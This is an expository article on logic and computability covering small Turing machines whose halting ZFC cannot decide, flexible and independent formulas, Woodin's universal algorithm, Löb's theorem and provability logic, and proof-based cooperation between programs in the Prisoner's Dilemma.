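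Stefan O'Rear tried the direct approach after all, with a program that searches for a contradiction in a theory equivalent to ZFC. This removed the need for SRP, and it also turned out to take far fewer states. O'Rear had a machine with 1,919 states by 15 May 2016 and one with 748 by the end of the month. BusyBeaverWiki lists the later reductions:

| States | Date | Found by | Known computer-checked proof |
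|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | no |
| 1,919, then 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | no |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | no |
| 643, then 636 | July and August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | no |
| 588, 549, then 432 | July and August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | no |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | no |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT | yes |
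| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT | yes |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | yes |

O'Rear's machine and the later ones are versions of FindContradiction. PA proves that such a machine halts if and only if ZFC's diagonal program does. These machines need fewer states than a machine for the diagonal program itself, which would also have to build its own description and recognise statements about it.

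We can save states by writing the same search more compactly, by improving the compiler, or by searching a theory that has simpler axioms but is consistent if and only if ZFC is. O'Rear's machines already searched such a theory, which leaves out two of ZFC's axioms, choice and regularity. Regularity rules out sets that contain themselves, among other things. In a written exchange about the record machines, Ligocki and House explain why leaving it out is harmless. Even without regularity, we can pick out the sets built up in stages from the empty set and translate each statement about all sets into a statement about only these sets. The smaller theory proves the translation of every axiom of ZF (ZFC without choice), including regularity. So we could translate any proof of a contradiction in ZF, line by line, into one in the smaller theory. A similar translation, which uses a class of sets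 that Gödel defined, deals with the axiom of choice.

Wade's 432-state machine searches the same axioms as O'Rear's, so the savings up to that point came from better code and compilers. The 230-state machine searches a different theory, which the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) described as surprisingly small. It appears to have just one axiom schema, a template that produces an axiom for each formula of a certain kind.

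A mistake in one of these machines would be hard to notice, because a machine with a bug may also run forever. Ligocki judged that all the results down to 432 states could contain minor bugs, and knew of nobody who had looked into verifying them formally. The proof assistant Rocq has checked proofs for the three smallest machines, and Claude helped write all three. The current record is therefore better verified than the much larger machines before it.

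Stronger theories can predict some of these machines. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), on 16 November 2026 a user called svennik-alt-account used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. The machine does not break the record for ZFC, because ZFC can prove that it never halts. This follows from a computer-checked proof, included with the result, that New Foundations is no stronger than a set theory that ZFC proves consistent. PA cannot prove that the machine never halts, because if PA proved that New Foundations is consistent, New Foundations could prove it too, which would contradict the second incompleteness theorem. BusyBeaverWiki also lists a 493-state machine for a theory stronger than ZFC, which adds large-cardinal axioms to it.

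Nobody knows how small such a machine can be. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with n states takes. A theory that proves the value of BB(n) can also prove whether any machine with n states halts, because a machine still running after BB(n) steps never halts. Mathematicians have proved the value of BB(5) by methods that ZF can formalise, so a machine that ZFC cannot predict needs at least six states.

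The same idea shows how much information a busy beaver number contains. Let b be the value of BB(215). If we add "BB(215) = b" to PA as an axiom, the new theory can prove that the 215-state machine is still running after b steps and therefore never halts. The theory thus proves that ZFC is consistent, an observation Aaronson credits to Oscar Cunningham. So ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove the value of BB(215). Aaronson has conjectured that ZFC does not determine BB(20) and that PA does not determine BB(10).

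## Programs that could consistently produce any output

T cannot rule out any number as the output of the diagonal program D. A small change to D's search gives a program F that takes a number as input and for which T cannot rule out any function. For every function from whole numbers to whole numbers, however complicated, there is a model of T in which F computes it.

### One program for every function

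A finite table is a finite list of inputs with one value for each, such as 0 → 5, 1 → 2, 2 → 9. F matches a table if, on every input in the table, F outputs the value listed there. These are F's instructions on input x:

```
for each proof P in T, shortest first:
    if P proves "F does not match t" for some finite table t:
        if t has a value for x: output that value and halt
        otherwise: run forever
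```

If T is consistent, then so is T + "F matches t", for every finite table t. Suppose T + "F matches t" is inconsistent for some t. Then T proves that F does not match t, so F's search finds a proof that F does not match some table t′, possibly different from t. The search does not depend on the input, so F takes all its values from t′ and therefore matches t′. Since t′ is finite, T can prove that F matches t′ by checking the run for each entry. But T also proves that F does not match t′, so T is inconsistent. The same reasoning shows that, if T is consistent, F runs forever on every input on an ordinary computer.

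For any function f, we can add to T the axioms "F outputs f(0) on input 0", "F outputs f(1) on input 1" and so on, one for each ordinary number. If the extended theory were inconsistent, a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms. Those axioms mean only that F matches a finite table, which we know is consistent with T. So the extended theory is consistent and has a model, in which F outputs f(n) on every ordinary number n. Logicians call this a compactness argument.

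Gitman (2017), in *Computable processes which produce any desired output in the right nonstandard model*, credits the result to Joel David Hamkins. The result covers functions that no algorithm computes, such as the function that gives 1 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't. This does not conflict with Turing's theorem, because the program that produces these outputs takes a nonstandard number of steps in the model. Gitman also points out that a program that halts on every ordinary input gives the same outputs for those inputs in every model, so only a program that never halts on some ordinary input can give different outputs in different models.

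F contains no information about f, so we can't use it to learn anything about f. In the model where F computes f, the search ends at a "proof" about a table that has an entry for every ordinary number. The table is finite inside the model because its length is one of the model's numbers, though a nonstandard one. The table contains all of f because we put f into the axioms to find the model, and F only looks up the values.

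### Independent and flexible formulas

Logicians first proved results of this kind about formulas. A formula A(x) is independent over T if, for every set X of ordinary numbers, T remains consistent when we add A(n) as an axiom for every n in X and not-A(n) for every n outside X. Andrzej Mostowski proved in 1961 that such formulas exist, and we can construct one from F. Let A(x) be "F outputs 1 on input x". For any X, let f(n) be 1 if n is in X and 0 otherwise. In the model where F computes f, A(n) is true for every n in X and false for every n outside X, so T is consistent with the added axioms.

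If A(x) is independent, the only combinations of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on that T proves are those guaranteed by pure logic, such as "A(7) or not-A(7)". T cannot prove even a weak connection such as "A(7) or A(8)". This is a stronger requirement than T leaving each statement undecided. For example, T neither proves nor refutes "D outputs n" for any n, but "D outputs x" is not independent, because T proves that D does not output both 7 and 8.

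Kripke (1962), in *"Flexible" Predicates of Formal Number Theory*, introduced a different notion. In its modern form, a formula C(x) is flexible for a class of formulas if, for every B(x) in the class, T is consistent with the statement

for every x, C(x) ↔ B(x).

Kripke's proof, which Blanck (2017), in *Contributions to the Metamathematics of Arithmetic*, sets out in detail, starts from a function that works like D and treats its output as the code of a formula. In terms of D, let C(x) be

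"D outputs the code of a Σ1 formula, and x satisfies that formula".

A Σ1 formula B(x) asserts that some finite search involving x succeeds. C(x) is also a Σ1 formula, because a single search can run D until it produces an output, decode that output and carry out the search it describes. If B(x) has code k, the theory T + "D outputs k" is consistent and proves that C(x) and B(x) hold for the same x. So C(x) is flexible for Σ1 formulas.

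No formula can be flexible for a class that contains the formula's negation, because "C(x) if and only if not-C(x)" is a contradiction. So this C(x) cannot be flexible for all formulas of arithmetic. A Σ2 formula says that there is a number with a property that may involve checking all numbers, a Σ3 formula adds one more alternation between "there is" and "for all", and so on. Kripke's method still works at each level, so for every n ≥ 1 there is a Σn formula that is flexible for all Σn formulas.

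Every formula that is flexible for Σ1 formulas is also independent. For any finite pattern, such as "true of 3 and 5 but false of 0, 1, 2 and 4", we can take B(x) to be "x = 3 or x = 5", and compactness then gives the infinite patterns. The converse fails. The formula "F outputs 1 on input x" is independent, but PA proves that F halts only on inputs in a single finite table. The formula therefore cannot agree everywhere with "x = x", which is true of every number.

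Independence lets us choose exactly which ordinary numbers satisfy A(x), even if no formula defines the set we choose, but it gives no direct control over nonstandard numbers. Flexibility makes C(x) agree with B(x) on all the model's numbers, but B(x) may hold for different numbers in that model than in the standard model. Blanck's example is the formula "T is inconsistent and x = x". If T is consistent, no number satisfies this formula in the standard model, but every number satisfies it in a model of T where Con(T) is false. So C(x) may agree with the formula in both models and still hold for no numbers in one and all numbers in the other.

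According to Enayat (2004), in *Re: Flexible Predicates*, Kripke's paper reached its journal on 11 March 1960 and Mostowski's reached a different journal on 30 April. Kripke was 19 at the time. According to Isaacson (2026), in *Kripke on Gödel Incompleteness*, his teachers at Harvard discouraged publishing further work on modal logic, and Kripke later recalled publishing this paper "almost to show that I could do something else". When the two met in Helsinki in 1962, Mostowski called Kripke's version an essential improvement because it applied to much weaker theories.

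Shavrukov (2004) noted that Kripke's published theorem is slightly weaker than the modern one. Kripke's theorem guarantees agreement with at least one Σn definition of each set that has one, whereas the modern theorem guarantees agreement with every Σn formula. These guarantees differ because two formulas can define the same set of ordinary numbers without T being able to prove that they do. Kripke's proof establishes both theorems.

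### Woodin's universal algorithm

Once F has found a table in a model, F's values stay the same in every end-extension of that model. An end-extension of a model M is a larger model N whose extra numbers are all greater than every number in M. For example, every nonstandard model of PA is an end-extension of the ordinary numbers. If a program halts in M, its whole run is also in N, so it halts there with the same output. If D outputs 7 in M, then it also outputs 7 in N. A program that does not halt in M may halt in N.

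W. Hugh Woodin found a program that always leaves room for more output. This program, which we can call U, does not halt with a single result but lists numbers one after another as it runs. Woodin published the theorem in *A Potential Subtlety Concerning the Distinction between Determinism and Nondeterminism* (2011). Hamkins (2018), in *The Modal Logic of Arithmetic Potentialism and the Universal Algorithm*, calls U the universal algorithm and states the theorem in four parts. If T is consistent, then:

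1. PA proves that U lists only finitely many numbers.
2. Suppose that U lists exactly the sequence s in some model M of T, and that t is any finite sequence in M that begins with s. Then M has an end-extension that is also a model of T and in which U lists exactly t.
3. If T is sound, U lists nothing when run on the ordinary numbers.
4. So if T is sound, then for every finite sequence there is a model of T in which U lists exactly that sequence.

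In parts 1 and 2, "finite" means finite by the model's own standards, so the length may be a nonstandard number.

U lists nothing in the ordinary numbers, but they have an end-extension in which U lists 3, 1, 4. That model has an end-extension in which U lists 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, and another in which it lists 3, 1, 4, 2. No model is an end-extension of both of these, because U's fourth number would have to be both 1 and 2.

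### Hamkins's proof

A natural first attempt violates part 1. The program keeps looking for proofs that its list does not end in some particular way, and whenever it finds one, it makes the list end that way. In a model where Con(T) is false, every statement has a "proof" in T, so the program would add numbers forever.

U avoids this by using less of T each time it succeeds. It works in stages numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let Last(n, r) be the statement "stage n is U's last successful stage, and U adds exactly the numbers r at that stage". U's instructions are:

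```
start with n = 0 and no limit on the axioms
repeat:
    look for a number k below the current limit and a refutation
        of Last(n, r), for some finite list r,
        that uses only the first k axioms of T
    when the search succeeds:
        add the numbers r to the output
        make k the new limit and increase n by 1
```

The values k₀, k₁, … of k at stages 0, 1, … get smaller at every successful stage, and PA proves that whole numbers cannot decrease forever. So U has only finitely many successful stages. It adds finitely many numbers at each one, which proves part 1.

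The rest of the proof depends on every kₙ being nonstandard. Mostowski showed that a theory like PA can prove the consistency of each finite part of itself. For any fixed level of complexity, there is a formula that defines truth for statements up to that level, although Tarski's theorem rules out a formula that does this for all of arithmetic. PA can use the formula for a given level to prove that the true statements at that level do not lead to a contradiction. Each level needs its own formula and proof, and PA can't combine these proofs into one that covers all levels, because that would prove PA's consistency.

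Suppose U has a successful stage in a model M of T. By part 1, it has a last successful stage, n. Let r be the numbers U adds there. Then Last(n, r) is true in M, but U has found a refutation of it from the first kₙ axioms of T. If kₙ were standard, those axioms and Last(n, r) would be true in M and below some fixed level of complexity. By Mostowski's theorem, they could not lead to a contradiction in M, so M could not contain the refutation. Hence kₙ is nonstandard. The limits at earlier stages were larger, so they are nonstandard too.

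Part 3 follows because the standard model has no nonstandard numbers, so U never succeeds there. Hamkins also gives a direct argument that needs only Σ1-soundness. If U had a last successful stage on an ordinary computer, T could verify the run up to that point. T would also prove that this stage is not the last to add those numbers, and therefore that the next stage succeeds. That Σ1 statement is false, so T would not be Σ1-sound.

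For part 2, suppose U lists s in M, and let t be s followed by r. If M is the standard model, we first replace it with a nonstandard end-extension in which the same statements are true. Let n be the first stage that does not succeed. All the limits so far are nonstandard, so we can choose a nonstandard k below all of them, because the number just before a nonstandard number is also nonstandard. Stage n does not succeed, so M contains no refutation of Last(n, r) from T's first k axioms. Those axioms together with Last(n, r) are therefore consistent in M.

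Every consistent theory has a model, by Gödel's completeness theorem. The proof of this theorem can be carried out inside M, and it gives a new model N that is definable in M by arithmetical formulas. Each number m in M corresponds to the number in N that we reach from 0 in m steps, and induction in M shows that every number in N below that one also corresponds to a number in M. So N is an end-extension of M. N satisfies all of T's axioms, because each axiom has an ordinary position in the list and k is larger than every ordinary number. Last(n, r) also holds in N, so in N, U adds r after s, never succeeds again, and therefore lists exactly t.

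Part 4 follows from the other parts, since we can start with the ordinary numbers and an empty list. This argument relies on the theory being sound. In every model of the unsound theory PA + not-Con(PA), there is a "proof" of a contradiction from that theory, so U's first search succeeds and its list is not empty.

### What the algorithm adds to the older results

Hamkins uses U to derive Mostowski's theorem. For each number n, the statement "n is not on U's list" is true of the ordinary numbers if T is sound, and any pattern of truth and falsehood among these statements is consistent with T. U also gives a version of the result about functions. For any infinite sequence of numbers, there is a model of T in which U lists a sequence of nonstandard length that begins with that infinite sequence. Other logicians had argued that Woodin's theorem should be treated as a consequence of the older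 results on independence. Hamkins prefers to derive those results from Woodin's theorem because U makes them so easy to prove.

Mostowski's and Kripke's theorems show only that some model of T has the behaviour we want, while part 2 lets us, in almost any situation, extend the model we already have to get that behaviour. Any model has an end-extension in which "7 is on U's list" is true, and the statement remains true in all further end-extensions. Hamkins calls such a statement a button. "The last number on U's list is even" is a switch, because we can make it true, then false, then true again by moving to further end-extensions.

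We can also use the last number on U's list to code a formula, as Kripke's construction does with the output of D. This gives a Σ2 formula with a stronger kind of flexibility. For every model M of T and every Σ2 formula B(x), the two formulas agree in some end-extension of M. The same works at higher levels. It cannot work at level Σ1 without restrictions, because a Σ1 formula that is true of some number in M stays true of that number in every end-extension, so it can't come to agree with a formula that is true of nothing. Blanck left open whether a Σ1 version that allows for this obstacle holds.

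Woodin's original theorem applied only to countable models, whose elements we can arrange in an infinite list. Gitman and Hamkins credit Rasmus Blanck and Ali Enayat with extending the theorem to every model of T, including the uncountable ones. In his thesis, Blanck instead credits unpublished work by Enayat and Volodya Shavrukov, and describes his joint paper with Enayat as extending the countable case to theories weaker than PA. The proof above does not use countability.

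In the continuation of *Computable processes can produce arbitrary outputs in nonstandard models*, Gitman sketches a different proof, which also covers models of any size. Its program requires the proof at each successful stage to have a smaller code number than the previous one, instead of limiting the axioms. These code numbers can't decrease forever either, so the list is again finite.

The result had circulated for two decades before Woodin published it. Enayat heard of it from Woodin in 1991 and later saw that it follows from work by Mostowski and Kripke, combined with the completeness theorem carried out inside a model. In 2012 Shavrukov sent colleagues an argument much like Hamkins's, and he later observed that Woodin's theorem is a special case of a construction Berarducci had published in 1990. He called this "a curious instance of the part growing more glamorous than the whole".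 Albert Visser noticed a similarity to the "refugee" argument in proof theory, and Blanck's version uses a technique of Robert Solovay's. Both the argument and the technique are related to Löb's theorem.

### Does the algorithm blur determinism?

Woodin presented the theorem as part of an argument about physics. In the argument, U is the program for a set of physical laws, and t is the record of a great many quantum coin flips. "Extending time" while keeping all the laws gives a new universe in which U prints exactly t, following anything it had already printed. A deterministic process thus produces the record of a random one. Woodin describes this as coding information into time.

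In Gitman's explanation of the argument, a model of T represents a universe, T's axioms represent its laws, and the model's numbers represent its moments of time. An end-extension adds later moments and keeps the laws, so an observer from the old universe would never see a law broken. Yet U can print any finite sequence in the new universe. Gitman concludes that the distinction between determinism and nondeterminism effectively blurs if we consider all the universes with the same laws.

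However, U never behaves randomly in any of these models, whereas a quantum coin can land heads or tails on the first toss. U's instructions determine each step from the one before, and its first k steps are the same in every model, for every ordinary number k. Its output can differ between models only at nonstandard steps. If T is sound, U prints nothing at any ordinary step, so someone who runs it on a real computer will never see any output.

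Woodin's argument has more force if determinism means that the laws and the initial state together imply everything that ever happens. By the compactness argument, no theory like T can rule out nonstandard models, so T alone does not determine what U prints over the whole of time. The disagreement is then about whether anything besides T picks out the ordinary numbers. Someone who thinks that "the ordinary numbers" has a definite meaning, whatever axioms we choose, will say that U prints nothing and that T is too weak to prove it. Someone who regards all models of T as equally good will say that there is no single answer.

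Even the second view has to accept that U prints the coin's results only in universes where the laws are inconsistent by the universe's own arithmetic. Hamkins reports a theorem of Blanck and Enayat that Woodin's original program lists something in a model exactly when Con(T) is false there. Adding to the laws the statement that they are consistent therefore excludes every universe in which this program prints anything. The stronger laws have their own universal algorithm, just as T + Con(T) has its own diagonal program, so we can repeat Woodin's argument with a new program. But the coin can also land heads in a universe where the laws are consistent by that universe's arithmetic. Woodin's theorem supports a claim about how much a list of laws can settle, and gives little reason to think that a deterministic machine could behave like a coin.

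### A formula that changes while the numbers stay the same

D, F and U can vary between models only if the models have different natural numbers. Two models with the same natural numbers contain the same runs of every program, so they agree about every output. A quantity that varies while the natural numbers stay fixed must therefore come from something other than a program. Hamkins's abstract for *The universal algorithm and the universal finite set* describes a set-theoretic analogue of U, a definition that can pick out any finite set in a suitable model of set theory.

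In *A Formula for Any Real Number, Maybe*, Hanson and Watson (2026) give a formula for a real number that looks much like those in a calculus textbook. A textbook might, for example, define the constant e as the least upper bound of (1 + 1/(n + 1))ⁿ⁺¹ over all whole numbers n. Hanson and Watson's formula applies several least upper bounds and greatest lower bounds in a row, first over real numbers and then over whole numbers, to an expression built from arithmetic and powers. It contains three particular whole numbers, A, B and C. For every non-negative real number r of a very broad kind, the formula equals r in some model of ZFC.

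These real numbers are the ones in L, the smallest universe of sets that Gödel's step-by-step construction produces. They include every computable real number and many that no program can compute. Hanson and Watson estimate that they include all but two or three of the real numbers with their own Wikipedia articles.

The models are well-founded, meaning they have no infinite chain of sets in which each contains the next. All well-founded models have the same natural numbers, so every program gives the same output in all of them. But they can have different real numbers, and the formula's bounds range over all the real numbers in the model. Hanson and Watson contrast this formula with a similar one that uses only whole numbers. ZFC can't settle that formula's value either, but the value changes only if the natural numbers do.

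To make the value equal r, the proof stores r's binary digits in a pattern among the real numbers of the model. Some real numbers can be used to construct others by Gödel's method, and two real numbers belong to the same degree if each can be constructed from the other. By a theorem of Adamowicz, real numbers can be added to L so that the degrees form a ladder with one or two degrees on each rung. Every second rung stores a digit of r by having either one degree or two, and the rungs in between are spacers. The formula describes the unique real number whose digits are stored this way.

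The last part of the formula is essentially a small computer built from arithmetic, and A, B and C are its program. This program is the same in every model and does nothing unusual. The freedom in the formula's output comes from the bounds over all real numbers, which no computer can check one by one. So the reply that the ordinary run outputs nothing does not apply to Hanson and Watson's formula, but the formula is also not something anyone could run.

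The method also has a limit if certain large-cardinal axioms are true. In that case, there is a real number s that is not the formula's value in any model of the form L[y]. Here y is a real number, and L[y] is the smallest model that contains y and all the ordinals (the numbers that measure the length of Gödel's construction). Once y encodes enough information, all these models agree about the formula, so it can no longer take new values.

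In *Logical Dependence of Physical Determinism on Set-theoretic Metatheory*, Clarke-Doane (2025) applies this kind of independence to physics. Clarke-Doane calls a theory deterministic if its equations have a unique solution, and compares two incompatible additions to ZFC, the axiom that every set belongs to L and a strong large-cardinal axiom. In one example, a parameter depends on whether a certain statement about real numbers is true. The system has one state of lowest energy under the large-cardinal axiom and two if every set belongs to L. In another example, a heat equation has a unique solution under each axiom, but the solutions differ because the starting temperatures depend on a statement that is true under one axiom and false under the other.

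This second example is closer to Woodin's argument, since U also has exactly one run in each model and its output differs between models. Clarke-Doane built the examples to depend on the axioms, and does not claim that ordinary textbook equations do. No one has settled whether any viable physical theory depends on set-theoretic axioms in this way.

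## Löb's theorem and predictions that make themselves true

The diagonal program D does what T proves it will not do. The program Y does what T proves it will do:

```
for each proof P in T, shortest first:
    if P proves "Y halts": halt
```

Y's instructions are equally consistent with two outcomes. Either T has a proof that Y halts, so Y finds it and halts, or T has no such proof and Y searches forever. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked the same question about sentences: if T proves that K is equivalent to "T proves K", does T prove K? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Martin Löb showed three years later that T does prove K, and Y halts for the same reason.

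### Löb's theorem and its proof

Let □A stand for the arithmetical statement that T proves A. Löb's theorem is:

> If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

In Y's case, A is "Y halts". T can prove □A → A from Y's instructions, because if there is a proof that Y halts, Y's search will reach it and Y will halt. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that Y halts. Y finds that proof, or a shorter one, and halts. This argument doesn't require T to be consistent.

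The proof of the theorem uses three facts about provability:

1. If T proves A, then T proves □A.
2. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. T proves □A → □□A.

The first holds because T can check any particular proof, and the second because we can join a proof of A → B to a proof of A. We get the third by proving the first inside T, which takes the same kind of induction as the proof that D halts exactly when T is inconsistent.

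Now suppose T proves □A → A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence Q such that T proves

Q ↔ (□Q → A).

So Q is equivalent to "if T proves Q, then A". T proves each of these lines in turn:

1. □Q → □(□Q → A), by facts 1 and 2, because T proves Q → (□Q → A).
2. □Q → (□□Q → □A), from line 1 by fact 2.
3. □Q → □□Q, by fact 3.
4. □Q → □A, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □Q → A, from line 4 and our assumption that T proves □A → A.
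6. Q, because line 5 is equivalent to Q.
7. □Q, from line 6 by fact 1.
8. A, from lines 5 and 7.

When A is "Y halts", these lines are the outline of an actual proof that Y can find. Nothing in it is circular.

A shorter proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □A → A. Then T + not-A proves that T does not prove A. But if T + not-A were inconsistent, T would prove A, so T + not-A proves its own consistency. No consistent theory of this kind can do that, so T + not-A is inconsistent, and therefore T proves A. Conversely, the second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is "0 = 1", since □A → A is then equivalent to Con(T).

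By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves A, then A" only when it already proves A. The theorem therefore can't be used to prove arbitrary statements. To use it on "2 + 2 = 5", we would first need T to prove "if T proves 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5", and a consistent T can't prove this. Similarly, a consistent T can't prove that D does not output 7. The conditional "if T proves that D does not output 7, then D does not output 7" is therefore true, but T can't prove it.

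### Provability logic

The proof of Löb's theorem never looks inside A or at the details of T's proofs. The logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, keeps only this level of detail. Its formulas contain letters such as p, the usual logical connectives, □, and the symbol ⊥ for a contradiction. So □⊥ means "T is inconsistent" and ¬□⊥ is Con(T). GL has all the laws of ordinary propositional logic and two axioms for □:

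- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

GL has two rules. From A and A → B we can infer B, and if GL proves A, it also proves □A. The second axiom is Löb's theorem as a statement inside T, and fact 3 follows from the axioms. Timothy Smiley was the first to state the second axiom in this form, in a 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics that did not cover arithmetic.

GL lacks the axiom □A → A, which logics of knowledge usually include because whatever someone knows is true. Adding it to GL would give □⊥ → ⊥ and hence, by Löb's axiom, a contradiction.

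We can check formulas without letters, such as ¬□⊥, using a row of "worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A formula □A is true in a world if A is true in every world with a smaller number. World 0 has no smaller worlds, so every formula that begins with □ is true there, including □⊥. World 0 therefore represents the case where T is inconsistent. In world 1, T is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent, as PA + not-Con(PA) does. A formula without letters is provable in GL exactly when it is true in every world. If T is sound, the formula's actual truth value is the value it has in every world with a large enough number.

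### Four kinds of self-reference

Suppose p is equivalent to a formula A(p) in which every p is inside a □. By the fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, there is a formula B without p such that GL proves B ↔ A(B), and all such formulas are equivalent. We can therefore replace the self-referring definition with an ordinary one. Without the restriction on p, there may be no solution, as with p ↔ ¬p, or more than one, as with p ↔ p, which every sentence satisfies.

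Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* shows how to find B by working through the worlds. For p ↔ ¬□p, we start in world 0, where □p is true, so p is false. In world 1, □p is false because p was false in world 0, so p is true. In every later world □p is still false, so p is still true. So p is false only in world 0, which makes it equivalent to ¬□⊥. The same method gives all four of the simplest cases:

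| Condition | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and later | p is equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □¬p | true | false | false | □⊥ |
| p ↔ ¬□p | false | true | true | Con(T) |
| p ↔ □p | true | true | true | a logical truth |
| p ↔ ¬□¬p | false | false | false | ⊥ |

The first two rows describe the machine M, which halts when it finds a proof that it never halts. In the first row, p is "M halts", and in the second, p is "M never halts", which is Gödel's sentence. The last two rows describe Y, where p is "Y halts" in the third row and "Y never halts" in the fourth.

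We can also read p as "the agent presses the button", where the agent can ask an oracle what T proves. The four conditions are then four rules for using the oracle's answer. If T is consistent, the results are:

| The agent presses the button exactly when | What it does | Does T prove this? |
|---|---|---|
| T proves that it does not press | does not press | no |
| T does not prove that it presses | presses | no |
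| T proves that it presses | presses | yes |
| T does not prove that it does not press | does not press | yes |

In the first two rows, the agent does the opposite of what T proves, so T can't prove what it will do, though T + Con(T) can. In the last two rows, the agent does what T proves, and T can prove what it will do. Under the fourth rule, the agent does not press the button, although all it needs in order to press is the absence of a proof that it won't. This is because the rule makes "the agent does not press" equivalent to its own provability, so by Löb's theorem T proves it. The first rule resembles one that researchers use to protect agents from misleading proofs about actions they will not take.

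The fixed-point theorem covers only conditions about whether a proof exists. The symbol □ cannot express which of two proofs comes first, so the theorem does not cover Rosser's sentence or "D outputs 7". The order of proofs also matters for a natural variant of Y that looks for a proof of "this program outputs n", for any n, and outputs the n from the first proof it finds. We can't apply Löb's theorem directly to "it outputs 7", because T can't rule out that T is inconsistent and the program finds a proof about 8 first.

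### Solovay's function

In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL leaves out no facts that PA can prove about its own provability, so these calculations miss no such facts when T is PA. A formula of GL becomes a sentence of arithmetic when we replace its letters with sentences of arithmetic and read □ as "PA proves". If GL proves the formula, then PA proves every sentence obtained this way. Solovay proved the converse, that if PA proves all these sentences, then GL proves the formula.

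The proof starts with a formula A that GL does not prove. Krister Segerberg showed that any such formula is false at the root of some finite tree of worlds. The formula □A is true at a world if A is true at every world after it in the tree. Solovay turned the tree into a statement about arithmetic by writing a program, S, that moves through it.

S begins at an extra node placed before the root and goes through PA's proofs. As *The Σ₁ Provability Logic of HA* (2014) explains, S moves from its current node to a later node w only when it finds a proof that it does not end up at w. If the tree consists of the starting node and ten branches of length one, S is the diagonal program D limited to ten outputs. In a taller tree, S can move several times, as Woodin's universal algorithm can. S never moves back and the tree is finite, so PA proves that S ends up at some node.

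If PA is Σ1-sound, S never leaves the starting node on an ordinary computer, for the same reason that Woodin's algorithm lists nothing there. If S moved and ended up at w, PA would prove the false Σ1 statement that S moves on from w.

S does move in some nonstandard models. Suppose it ends up at a node w after the starting node. Then:

- PA proves that S ends up at a node later than w, because it can verify that S reached w, and it has a proof that S does not stay there.
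- For each node v later than w, PA does not prove that S does not end up at v. If it did, S would find such a proof while at w and move to v. (PA has infinitely many proofs of each theorem, so S can't have passed them all.)

So if S ends up at w, then as far as PA can prove, S might end up at any node later than w, and nowhere else. This matches the rule for □ in the tree. We replace each letter p in A with the sentence "S ends up at a node where p is true", which turns A into a sentence of arithmetic, A*. Since A is false at the root, PA proves that if S ends up at the root, then A* is false. If PA proved A*, it would also prove that S does not end up at the root. S would find this proof and move to the root, but we know that S never leaves the starting node. So PA does not prove A*.

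De Jongh and colleagues later extended the theorem to every Σ1-sound theory with a modest amount of arithmetic, including many far weaker than PA. GL is therefore the same for very different theories, so it can't be used to distinguish them. It is also decidable, meaning an algorithm can check whether GL proves any given formula, although no algorithm can do this for PA.

According to *Solovay's completeness without fixed points* (2017), every earlier proof of Solovay's completeness theorem used his central idea of building the sentences from fixed points. The paper gives a proof that doesn't use fixed points. *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search* (2026) still uses Solovay's method and describes a version for pairs of theories, such as PA and ZF, in which some moves require a proof in one theory and others a proof in the other.

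### Programs that cooperate by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. Each program can then base its choice on what the other will do.

The simplest such program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this is fragile, since adding a comment to one copy's code makes the two defect against each other. If each program instead simulates the other, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither program ever reaches an answer.

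*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. When FairBot plays against itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem possible, just as Y might either halt or run forever, but Vladimir Slepnev proved that the two copies cooperate.

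The proof works even if the two FairBots have different source code. Let C₁ be "the first cooperates with the second" and C₂ be "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves:

1. □C₂ → C₁ and □C₁ → C₂, from the programs' instructions.
2. □(C₁ and C₂) → (□C₁ and □C₂), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
3. □(C₁ and C₂) → (C₁ and C₂), from lines 1 and 2.
4. C₁ and C₂, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

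The result depends on which action needs a proof. If each program instead defected when it found a proof that the other defects, and cooperated otherwise, the same argument would show that both defect.

FairBot's definition requires an oracle, since no search can confirm that a proof does not exist. But a FairBot that searches only up to a large enough proof length also cooperates with itself, by a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. Two FairBots can cooperate even when their theories contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA + not-Con(PA) cooperates with one that searches in PA + Con(PA), because both theories include PA, which is enough to carry out the argument.

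*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot as an example of a Nash equilibrium between programs, where neither player can gain by submitting a different program. FairBot defects against a replacement that defects against it, and a replacement that cooperates does no better than before.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it would do better by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates if two conditions hold:

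- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA + Con(PA) proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

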